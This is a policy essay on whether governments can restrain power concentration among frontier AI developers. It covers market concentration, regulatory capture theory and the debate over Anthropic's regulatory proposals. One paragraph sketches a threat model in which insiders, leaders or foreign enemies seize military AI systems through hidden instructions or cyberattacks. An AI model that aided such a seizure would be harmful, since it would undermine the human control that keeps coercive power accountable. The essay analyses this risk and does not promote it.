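# Can government regulation restrain the concentration of power in AI companies? The state as regulator and as political actor

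## What concentration of power in AI means and what regulators can do about it

Concentration of power in artificial intelligence (AI) means that a few people or organisations hold a growing share of economic, political or coercive control, and fewer others can check it. The debate centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, of which the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Many people expect governments to restrain these companies before they grow too strong. Others answer that governments also compete for power and have their own reasons to want powerful AI companies at home.

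Lina Khan argued for the first view early, while she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law. Fortune (2023) reported her warning that a handful of businesses control the computing power and data that AI startups need, and that they could dominate AI as Google, Meta and Apple had dominated the internet. She thought early pressure from regulators could prevent this. *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI* makes a similar case for the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and says regulators already have many of the tools.

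In *The Big AI State*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen (2026) argues that the Trump administration does far more than deregulate. To pursue national dominance in technology, it lowers the risk of building data centres, opens foreign markets to American AI infrastructure and buys shares in key suppliers. Singh and Reuel, in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, likewise argue that states and AI companies can add to each other's power as well as erode it. Neither view treats the state as weak, and Chen wants to redirect its power rather than shrink it. The disagreement is mostly about what officials use that power for.

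### Four things called concentration

The most familiar sense of concentration is market share, or how much of the sales, usage or computing capacity a few firms hold. Competition authorities summarise it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share. Ten equal firms give 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly gives 100² = 10,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800.

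The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration doesn't measure control inside a company. Ten equal rivals would score only 1,000 even if each had a founder who ran it unchecked. *Extreme power concentration*, a study by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a reason to expect this kind of control to tighten. Large undertakings have always needed many people, and leaders have had to persuade them that the work was acceptable. As AI systems replace employees, leaders will need to persuade fewer people, and a very small group could direct an enormous AI workforce.

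Companies can also influence politics. Von Thun (2023), in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, expects large AI firms to use their wealth and perceived expertise to get softer rules. The economist Luigi Zingales, whose work Akimitsu (2026) draws on in *Artificial Intelligence*, described a loop in which market power gives a firm the means and the motive to acquire political power, and each then reinforces the other. Some influence requires no lobbying. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, includes the example of people handing more and more decisions to AI tools from the same two companies, whose owners gain influence over how society runs.

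The last form of concentrated power is control of coercive force, meaning armies, police and the systems that direct them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists military power grabs separately from economic concentration. Someone might use hidden instructions, political subversion or a cyberattack to seize the AI systems that run a military, and the culprit could be a foreign enemy, an insider at a supplier or a leader already in office. Because a leader in office could do this, a policy that moves AI capability from companies to the state may lower market concentration while raising the risk of a military power grab.

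Broad definitions hide such trade-offs. The expert study defines power centralisation as the gathering of power and resources in groups that own or can access powerful AI. All four senses fit this definition, so a lawmaker cannot use it alone to work out which of them a given rule would reduce.

### Why AI tends towards few firms

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) is an early economic account of foundation models, which are large AI models that many different products can build on. Training a model is expensive, but answering each additional query costs little. If training costs F and each answer costs c, the average cost of q answers is F/q + c. This falls as q grows, so a newcomer needs a large scale to match an established firm's costs. The same model can also plan a holiday or find errors in code, which spreads F over many industries. Vipra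 and Korinek concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one producer can serve more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition among less advanced models, for which computing power and skilled staff are easier to find.

The sums have grown since. Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, puts OpenAI's commitment to computing power for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. It also reports that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving users. This complicates the theory a little, because it means that c is far from negligible and scale helps less than it does in ordinary software. But the other half went to research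 and training, which a developer has to keep paying for to stay at the frontier.

Scarce inputs further limit how many companies can compete. Vipra and Korinek name data, skilled researchers and computing power. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon.

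Scarcity is worse further up the supply chain. Akimitsu calculated the HHI for each layer:

| Layer | HHI |
|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography (the machines that print circuits) | 10,000 |

Vertical integration, in which one company owns several successive stages of production, ties the layers together. Google designs its own AI chips, and Epoch AI credits them for making Google the largest owner of AI computing power. Google also runs a cloud business, trains frontier models and builds them into its search engine and office software. Partnerships can have a similar effect without a merger. Von Thun recounts that in 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake, and Anthropic committed to using Amazon's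 cloud and chips. A company that controls an input its rivals need can favour its own products or, at worst, cut the rivals off.

### How concentrated the market is now

Akimitsu's figure for model usage is low, and he argues that public debate has focused on the least concentrated layer. Spending is much more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic took 55% of what businesses spent on direct access to models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Those three shares alone produce an HHI of 4,067, more than twice the American threshold. One reason for the gap between usage and spending is that open models, which anyone can download and run, are cheap. In Menlo's data, they account for 19% of usage but 4% of spending. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites academic research with nearly the same split, in which closed models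 take about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 technology executives at large companies and found that OpenAI led with 56% of spending on models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. In both surveys, the company that the investor had backed came first. The surveys also differ in date and method, so part of the reversal may be real.

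Payment records from the billing company Ramp suggest that AI developers still face competition for business customers. The records show how many of Ramp's customers, mostly American, pay each developer. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) reports that Anthropic took the lead in April 2026. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that by October, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, whose share had risen by 2.2 percentage points in a month. The average price of model output had fallen 21% over the same month, faster than a company with little competition would usually cut its prices.

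Market shares in cloud computing are also shifting. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon held 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures published in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Amazon had lost three points in a year and Google had gained three, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), while SpaceX/xAI and Anthropic had entered the top ten as suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

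The leading AI companies change rank, but the group itself hardly changes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, observed in 2025 that the challengers of two years earlier had not altered the field much, and that the two most successful, OpenAI and Anthropic, were backed by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Vipra and Korinek predicted something close to this for the frontier, where very few firms compete and several of them supply or part-own one another.

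### The tools and their reach

Governments have at least nine kinds of instrument, and most of them work on only one part of the problem.

| Tool | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| Competition law | Abuse of a dominant position and cartels; in rare cases, a break-up |
| Merger control | Takeovers and some partnerships, but not a firm's own growth |
| Safety rules | How a developer tests, secures and releases a model, whatever the developer's size |
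| Licensing | Who may train or release a model at all |
| Disclosure | What outsiders know about models, incidents and deals |
| Liability | Harm that a victim can prove, usually after the event |
| Procurement conditions | Companies that want to sell to the government |
| Export controls | Chips, machinery and models that cross a border |
| Public ownership | Company decisions, through shares and votes, or a state-run alternative supplier |

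Competition specialists disagree about when regulators should act. Antitrust cases punish conduct after it has happened. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that rules set in advance would work better, because delay lets companies entrench themselves in the economy and in politics. To those who object that AI changes too fast for such rules, they reply that the basic structure of the supply chain has stayed fairly stable while the models change. They propose rules modelled on the law that governs railways and telephone networks: separate ownership of successive layers of the supply chain, equal access for all customers, systems that work together, and public alternatives to private suppliers. Vipra and Korinek also favour regulating the most advanced models like public utilities, with standards for price, quality and access.

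Geography is another limit. The most concentrated layers are under foreign or state control, so Akimitsu concludes that antitrust cannot reach them and that governments must use export controls and industrial policy (action to build up a chosen industry). These tools are also the most closely tied to national rivalry.

The listed tools work best on market share. Control inside a company is harder to regulate. Licensing or public ownership could impose conditions on who makes decisions, but an ordinary antitrust case leaves the founder in charge. Political influence is largely covered by laws on lobbying and election spending, which are not on the list. The relevant tool for coercive force is procurement, since a defence ministry sets the terms on which it buys military AI. But the ministry is then both regulator and customer, so someone else has to oversee it.

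### When safety and dispersal conflict

Safety rules aim to make models less dangerous, while rules against concentration aim to leave more people with power over AI. Von Thun criticizes laws such as the EU's AI Act for focusing on risk assessments and human oversight and giving little attention to the size of the companies involved. At worst, he argues, these laws drive smaller firms out of the market.

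Fixed costs again favour large firms. Suppose a testing requirement costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, and half of revenue for one with $20 million. Vipra and Korinek noted this risk when the heads of Google and OpenAI called for regulation in 2023. A threshold that exempts small developers reduces their burden but leaves their models outside the rule. The fact that a rule favours large firms does not show that they captured the regulator or that the rule is bad.

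Competition policy can also hinder safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, fears that rivalry pushes developers to neglect precautions and that the threat of antitrust action deters them from cooperating. His examples of useful cooperation include joint testing and an agreed pause once a model crosses a danger threshold. To a competition lawyer, a pause agreed among rivals resembles a cartel that restricts output. Felstead proposes official guidance and narrow legal protection for safety work. Vipra and Korinek would accept such guidance only if it ruled out collusion.

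Some safety proposals would openly concentrate power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would take over most of the largest training runs. According to the paper, this would improve security and raise safety standards, but it would also reduce the number of frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one" and require close supervision by Congress and the courts.

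### Able and willing

Whether the state can restrain frontier developers is therefore a separate question from whether it is willing to do so to keep power dispersed. Officials may have the legal authority and the staff but prefer large national champions, or they may sincerely want dispersal but lose in court.

Governments can also put pressure on AI companies for purposes other than spreading power more widely. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026) recounts how the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over who sets the terms for military use of its models, and how OpenAI soon afterwards accepted use for any lawful purpose. The episode is evidence that a government can put heavy pressure on a frontier developer, but not that it wants to disperse power. The Loop's *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* describes governments that increasingly see AI as a strategic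 capability to secure, and a government with that aim may prefer control over a strong company to having many weaker ones.

Some kinds of evidence help more with one of the two questions than the other. Statistical studies compare what business groups wanted with what governments did over many decisions. They can show whose preferences tend to win, but not why, and most of their data come from other industries. Interviews and internal documents are better evidence of motive, though people are careful about what they tell researchers, and the most sensitive conversations leave few records. Researchers can also use spending and voting records to compare a company's effort with the outcome. If a company spends heavily and loses, that is a sign that lawmakers can resist it, but if it wins, it may simply have backed politicians who already agreed with it.

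Court cases are the most direct evidence of a state's ability to restrain AI companies, because a judge decides whether the law covers the conduct and what remedy follows. They are weaker evidence of its willingness, since prosecutors choose which cases to bring and a new administration can drop or settle them. Industrial policy is better evidence of willingness, because subsidies, land and share purchases show which companies officials want to see grow. A confrontation between a government and a single developer can show how much pressure the state can apply, but the government's motive needs separate evidence. Comparing political systems helps to separate what states in general do from what one administration does. However, few governments have real leverage over frontier developers, and they differ in so many ways that no comparison can isolate a single cause.

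## Theories of regulatory capture

People who expect governments to restrain AI companies usually rely, knowingly or not, on the public-interest theory of regulation. It holds that markets sometimes fail, as when a monopolist overcharges or a factory pollutes its neighbours' water, and that regulators correct these failures on the public's behalf. The theory explains well why voters ask for regulation, but it assumes that officials will use their regulatory power as voters intended.

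George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, came to doubt that assumption after he and Claire Friedland studied the regulation of electricity companies. According to ProMarket (2022), a publication of the university's Stigler Center, they found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers. Stigler then asked who benefited from regulation.

### Stigler's market for regulation

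Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something that industries want and politicians can supply. Industries want it because the state can tax, subsidise, compel and forbid in ways that no company can. Stigler called the state "a potential resource or threat to every industry in the society" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018).

Stigler listed four things an industry might seek from the state. The most obvious is a subsidy, but a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it, so established firms often prefer a barrier to entry. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not let a single new trunk airline start up since 1938. An industry may also want the state to hold back substitutes and encourage products that go with its own, as butter producers would like less margarine and more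 bread. Finally, it may want officials to fix prices, because firms protected from newcomers can still undercut one another.

Politicians can grant all this, and in return they need votes and money, which an organised industry can deliver. Most voters will not punish the politicians, because following any one policy takes time and a single vote hardly affects the result. An industry can therefore win a rule that costs the public more than the industry gains.

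Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, while railways wanted to keep them off the road. Limits tended to be higher in states where farms had more trucks, and in states where long rail journeys made trucks less of a threat to the railways. This pattern fits his theory, but it is narrow evidence for his most famous claim, that an industry usually obtains its own regulation and is the main beneficiary of the rules. A later ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article. Stigler himself acknowledged that the state may impose regulation on an industry that does not want it. *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, points out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

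### Small groups, large groups and voters

Stigler's theory needs a reason why industries organise better than the public, which Mancur Olson had supplied in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Suppose a campaign costs C and would bring the group a total gain of G, of which one member receives the share s. That member will pay for the campaign alone only if sG is greater than C. In a small group s may be large enough, but in a group of millions it almost never is, so a large organisation usually has to offer its members something extra, such as cheap insurance, to get them to contribute.

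In a hypothetical case, a rule moves $3 billion a year from 150 million households to five firms. Each household loses $20 and each firm gains $600 million. Any one of the firms could fund a $50 million lobbying campaign alone and recover twelve times that amount in the first year. A householder who spent an afternoon reading the bill would probably give up time worth more than $20. Engstrom (2013) describes such unequal stakes as part of the classic account of capture. Dickinson (2026) applies the same logic to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*, and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules that lawmakers write to constrain them.

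If this were the whole story, regulated industries would always get the prices they wanted. Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, explained why they don't in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). He imagined a regulator who sets a price p to maximise political support, M(p, π). Support falls as the price rises, because consumers vote, and grows with the industry's profit π, because the industry rewards its friends. The regulator raises the price until the support lost among consumers equals the support gained from the industry:

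−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp)

Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so dπ/dp is zero there. A small price cut from that level costs the industry almost nothing and benefits every customer. A regulator who needs any votes will therefore set the price below the monopoly level, and one who also needs the industry's support will keep it above the competitive level. The industry gets part of what it wants, and gets less when voters become more attentive.

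Voters may have started to put pressure on politicians over AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that voters showed their unhappiness about AI in the November 2026 midterm elections. The Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, appear to be taking that unhappiness seriously. In Peltzman's model, such a shift should move policy towards what the public wants, even if the companies lobby as hard as before.

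### Too strict for entrants, too weak for everyone

The airlines in Stigler's example wanted a regulator that kept competitors out. A safety or quality standard can have a similar effect, so a company may support one even if it costs the company money. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs," a term from a 1983 article by Steven Salop and David Scheffman.

Suppose a rule requires every developer to spend $50 million a year on compliance. This is 0.25% of revenue for a firm that takes in $20 billion, but 25% for a firm that takes in $200 million, probably more than its whole profit. If the smaller firm leaves the market and the larger one can then raise its prices by just over 0.25% without losing sales, the larger firm comes out ahead. Whether a company complains about a rule's cost or accepts it is therefore weak evidence of whether the company expects to gain.

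In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the standard modern collection on the subject, the editors, political scientist Daniel Carpenter and historian David Moss, use the term "entry-barrier capture" for rules that shut out competitors. The newsletter mtslive gives New York's taxi licences as an extreme case and describes an AI equivalent, a regime so strict that only the existing frontier developers could bring models to market.

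In the opposite case, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture, an industry weakens the rules or their enforcement so that all firms, large and small, escape them. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) focus on this kind of capture in AI, where companies weaken or evade the law.

A rule can be weak even without regulatory capture. In a critique of one proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the government would have to evaluate a model before its release. But the evaluators could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if they missed their deadline. The rule would bind developers only to the extent that the agency had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. An industry that wanted to weaken such a law could lobby against the agency's budget without trying to change the law's text.

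The two kinds of capture call for opposite remedies. Lawmakers should narrow a rule that shuts out entrants, or exempt small firms from it, but they should strengthen a rule that is too weak. Knowing only that a regulator is captured is therefore not enough to decide whether its rules should be looser or tighter.

### What would prove capture

According to Carpenter and Moss, regulation is captured when an industry deliberately and repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. To prove capture, an investigator needs an arguable account of what the public interest required, evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry sought the change and could plausibly have caused it. Showing that a regulated firm got the policy it wanted is not enough, because that policy may also have been good for the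 public.

Carpenter and Moss concede that probably no case of regulatory capture is free of controversy, according to *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, The New Rambler's review of their book. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s comes closest, but even there they find the evidence weaker than most people suppose. Critics of AI regulation still use the board as a settled example. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the board's 40 years without a new trunk carrier as proof of what an industry can do to its regulator.

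The standard for proving capture may be too demanding, because companies rarely write down that they intend to harm the public, and people disagree about what the public interest is. But a lower standard would make it hard to tell capture from other failures, such as when regulators obey politicians or share a mistake with everyone else in the field. A former British regulator considers both possibilities in a chapter of *Making Good Financial Regulation* (Pagliari, Baxter and colleagues, 2021). Officials may also absorb an industry's outlook through friendship and admiration, without any bargain, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. This is a real risk in AI, where companies and evaluators hire from the same small pool of specialists.

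In their concluding chapter, Moss and Carpenter treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests make a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the regulation does net harm. Suppose a testing regime prevents $10 billion of damage a year and costs the public $1 billion in compliance and lost competition. If industry lobbying raised the cost to $2 billion, the regime would be weakly captured but still worth $8 billion a year. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation, perhaps all, is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. An essay in ProMarket concludes from this that capture alone seldom justifies dismantling a regulatory regime.

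### Frontier developers who ask for rules

Frontier developers have helped design the rules for their own industry from an early stage. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, registration and possibly licences for the most capable models. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among its authors, although they did not write on their employers' behalf.

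In 2026 the most prominent such voice was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted government to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. In September he called on developers to "pace the frontier", which meant slowing progress enough for safety work to catch up. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The newspaper noted that Stigler had addressed this question half a century earlier, when he argued that industries seek regulation for their own benefit.

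David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had been making the accusation for a year. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports his argument that Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules that only it can easily meet, which would remove startups and open models as competitors. Sacks compared the proposed agency to the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans queue for driving licences. Some AI executives had suggested a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks calling the self-regulatory part of this plan a "total fig leaf" for a new government regulator.

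In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, the conservative columnist Timothy Carney (2026) argues that "capture" is the wrong word. The term suggests that the public created a regulator and the industry later took control of it, but Carney argues that big business has no need to capture these regulations because it created them. His view is closer to Stigler's than the popular usage is, since Stigler wrote that industries acquire regulation and have it designed for their benefit. Some on the left share the suspicion. The New Republic compares AI executives to those of oil companies and says that they have a financial interest in rules that preserve their business model, though the magazine still wants stringent regulation.

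It is easy to show that a proposal for regulation came from industry, as the 2023 proposal did. To prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, an investigator must also show that the public loses. The industry was also divided. Amodei recalled in August that, six months earlier, most AI companies had been pushing to abolish state rules with no apparent federal replacement.

### Amodei's case for fair institutions

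Amodei made that remark in a post of 15 August 2026, five weeks before Carney's column. He was answering Gavin Baker, an investor who had accused Anthropic of wanting to keep powerful AI for itself and the government. Amodei first rejected the choice between using regulation to concentrate AI in a few chosen hands and distributing it widely. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley equate regulation with capture, while many outsiders see it as a limit on corporate power. He accepted neither view, because he thought the effect depends on what the regulation contains.

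He then argued that the first group overlooks "the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes". He compared these processes to the courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. He wrote that institutions at their best vest power in ideas rather than people.

The analogy between a court and an agency that tests frontier models is weaker than it looks. A court hears both sides in public, its judges seldom depend on either side for information, and the loser can appeal. The agency would deal with the same few companies every year and get most of its information from them. Amodei's argument holds for institutions that are already objective and fair, but capture theory tries to explain why many are not. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* offers a more useful way to compare institutions,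 finding that results depend less on whether a society uses regulators, courts or private arrangements than on whether the institution is centralised and whether anyone can contest it.

Amodei is more convincing in the rest of the post, which covers how rules should be designed. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The company also wanted stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and limits on pace that apply only to the best models. He argued that AI concentrates power in any case because of the scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as developers put more resources into them. Open models help only somewhat, since people still need chips to run them.

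Anthropic's June framework sets numerical thresholds for similar exemptions. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either have $500 million in AI revenue or spend $1 billion on research. The hypothetical firm with $200 million in revenue would normally be exempt, which removes much of Sacks's argument about startups. But if compliance cost $50 million, a firm that had just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 10% of its revenue on it, while Anthropic, whose annual revenue rate Kahn gives as $65 billion, would spend less than 0.1%.

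Townhall names Meta as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process. The content of the tests would threaten Meta more than their cost, since by the article's figures it made over $60 billion in profit the year before. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers of open models cannot guarantee some safeguards, because anyone who has the model can remove them. A test that required safeguards users cannot remove would therefore bar open models, however rich the developer. The danger might justify such a rule, but the rule would also help companies that sell closed models.

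The effect of pacing also depends on which companies it binds. Townhall says that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and would catch up unless Washington prevented it. A speed limit on the leaders alone would help followers catch up, as Amodei says. If the limit also bound the followers, it would preserve the current ranking. Even a limit on the leaders alone would let them agree to compete less with one another, which is why The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* calls the plan a cartel.

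Two later details count against the simplest form of the accusation. Townhall had complained that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic more than an audit. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that in proposals of 30 November, Amodei said companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new safety rules. According to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also treated his principles as a minimum and opposed any broad ban on state laws. A company that hoped to control one federal regulator would normally want such a ban, although a patchwork of state laws also raises fixed costs.

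Kahn concludes that larger firms do find compliance easier, but that regulation is seldom the main cause of concentration. San Francisco regulates its restaurants more heavily than the federal government regulates AI developers, yet the city has over 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is loose because opening a restaurant takes far less capital than developing frontier AI. Still, Kahn's conclusion fits the economics of AI, where training costs and scarce chips had limited the frontier to a few firms before any licence existed. Federal legislation has largely stalled, so Sacks's accusation remains a prediction about a regulator that Congress has not created.

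### Less regulation, or private regulators

To limit the danger of capture, Dickinson wants lawmakers to pass few laws aimed at AI and to rely instead on general rules against fraud and injury. Courts have developed these rules over centuries, and no industry designed them for itself. But courts usually act after someone has been hurt, and the damages from a catastrophic accident might be more than anyone could pay. mtslive adds that without regulation, developers would decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

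Dean Ball proposes something between the two. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. Those that were certified would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, under government supervision.

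Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and have poor political incentives. He also objects to rules based on model size. As the frontier advances, a threshold that covers only the leading companies today will later cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would regulate the company as a whole, including the models it uses only internally.

Under Ball's plan, no single agency would be worth capturing. However, the certifying bodies would compete for developers' business, and leniency might be the easiest way to win it. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend on the government being able to tell a lax inspection from an efficient one. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that private assessors are worth establishing when there are about five frontier developers, and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent.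 It also opposes blanket protection from lawsuits, because liability for severe harm gives companies a reason to take their other duties seriously. This is close to Amodei's November position and further from Ball's.

### Remedies and their record

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different check in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They thought regulators and companies often do better by cooperating than by fighting, but that close cooperation makes capture easier. Their solution, tripartism, adds a public-interest group as a third party. The group sees all the information the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations and can take the company to court if the regulator will not. A company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group. Because a company might still win over both, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the third-party role.

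There is encouraging but limited evidence that consumer representation can help guard against capture. Daniel Schwarcz reached this conclusion in Carpenter and Moss's volume after studying American insurance regulation, though he had only a few programmes to examine. In AI, people would fight over which group should fill this role. Townhall points out that investors in Anthropic also finance many of the nonprofits that campaign for AI safety, and expects a new agency to take its advisers from those nonprofits. It would help to let other groups, such as trade unions and developers of open models, compete for the role.

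Independent expertise addresses another weakness, the regulator's dependence on companies for information. Amodei's September essay proposed placing outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would see much more than a company chooses to publish, but they would also be in daily contact with the people they are meant to judge, where cultural capture is most likely. Sacks already disputes the independence of METR, an evaluation group Amodei named as suitable, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

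The evidence on how to pay inspectors is better. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the existing system, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Random checks would work less well in AI because the safety of a model is much harder to measure than emissions, but auditors chosen and paid by AI companies would have the same conflict of interest.

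Anthropic's June framework adopts part of this solution. It would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and would set up a system for rating and assigning them so that companies could not choose the most lenient one. Anthropic's own practice still falls short of this. The American Conservative reports that the company has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

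## Theories of the state and capital

Carney objected to the word "capture" because it implies that the regulator was once independent. Several schools of political theory also reject that assumption, or accept it only in part. Most of their main texts date from the 1950s to the 1980s and deal with car makers, banks and landowners. But these schools disagree about whether officials can act against large firms, and whose purposes officials serve when they do, and people argue over the same questions about AI companies today.

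### Competing groups and shared backgrounds

Pluralism was the leading view in American political science in the 1950s and 1960s. Pluralists treat government mainly as an arena where businesses, unions, churches and other groups press their demands. Different groups care about different issues, so none of them wins on every issue. Robert Dahl of Yale University provided the best-known evidence in *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. He traced who had proposed, changed or blocked decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. The influential people differed from one issue to the next, and business leaders who took part in redevelopment had little to do with the schools.

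Dahl's method is the best argument for pluralism, because it looks at decisions and does not assume that rich people must be powerful. But it misses power that keeps an issue from coming up for a decision. If a council never discusses a tax because it expects a factory owner to object, the owner has won without appearing in any record. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this criticism in 1962. Pluralists also had trouble explaining officials who acted before any group asked them to. The sociologist Theda Skocpol points out in *Bringing the State Back In* (1985) that the New Haven studies described Mayor Richard Lee's campaign for urban renewal at length but had no general account of why a mayor could do so much.

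*The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), by the British Marxist Ralph Miliband, rejects the pluralist view. Miliband accepted that groups compete but denied that they do so on anything like equal terms. Senior officials tend to come from business families or have close career and personal ties to business, and almost all of them take a capitalist economy for granted. Companies also have more money than unions and are better organised. They can present their wishes as the national interest and threaten economic trouble if they do not get them. In this account, companies do not need to capture a regulator, because an official who comes from the industry, as David Sacks came to the White House from venture capital, may already share its outlook.

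Dahl himself later accepted part of this criticism. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) argued that market capitalism favours democracy in some ways but also limits it, because it leaves citizens with very unequal political resources.

Miliband's claim about officials' backgrounds has the merit of being easy to check, but an official's background does not determine what they will do. Franklin Roosevelt came from a rich family and signed labour laws that most large employers strongly opposed. Governments quite often do things that businesses oppose, and anyone who explains policy by personal ties has to treat these cases as exceptions.

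### A state that disciplines capitalists

Nicos Poulantzas, a Greek political theorist who worked in Paris, thought it was normal for the state to act against particular capitalists while preserving the conditions for capital as a whole. He called the state's ability to do this relative autonomy. Because companies compete, each may gain from a practice that harms them all. Every factory owner in early industrial Britain could gain from cheap child labour, but together the owners risked wearing out the next generation of workers. Only the state could impose a limit, and only if no single group of owners controlled it.

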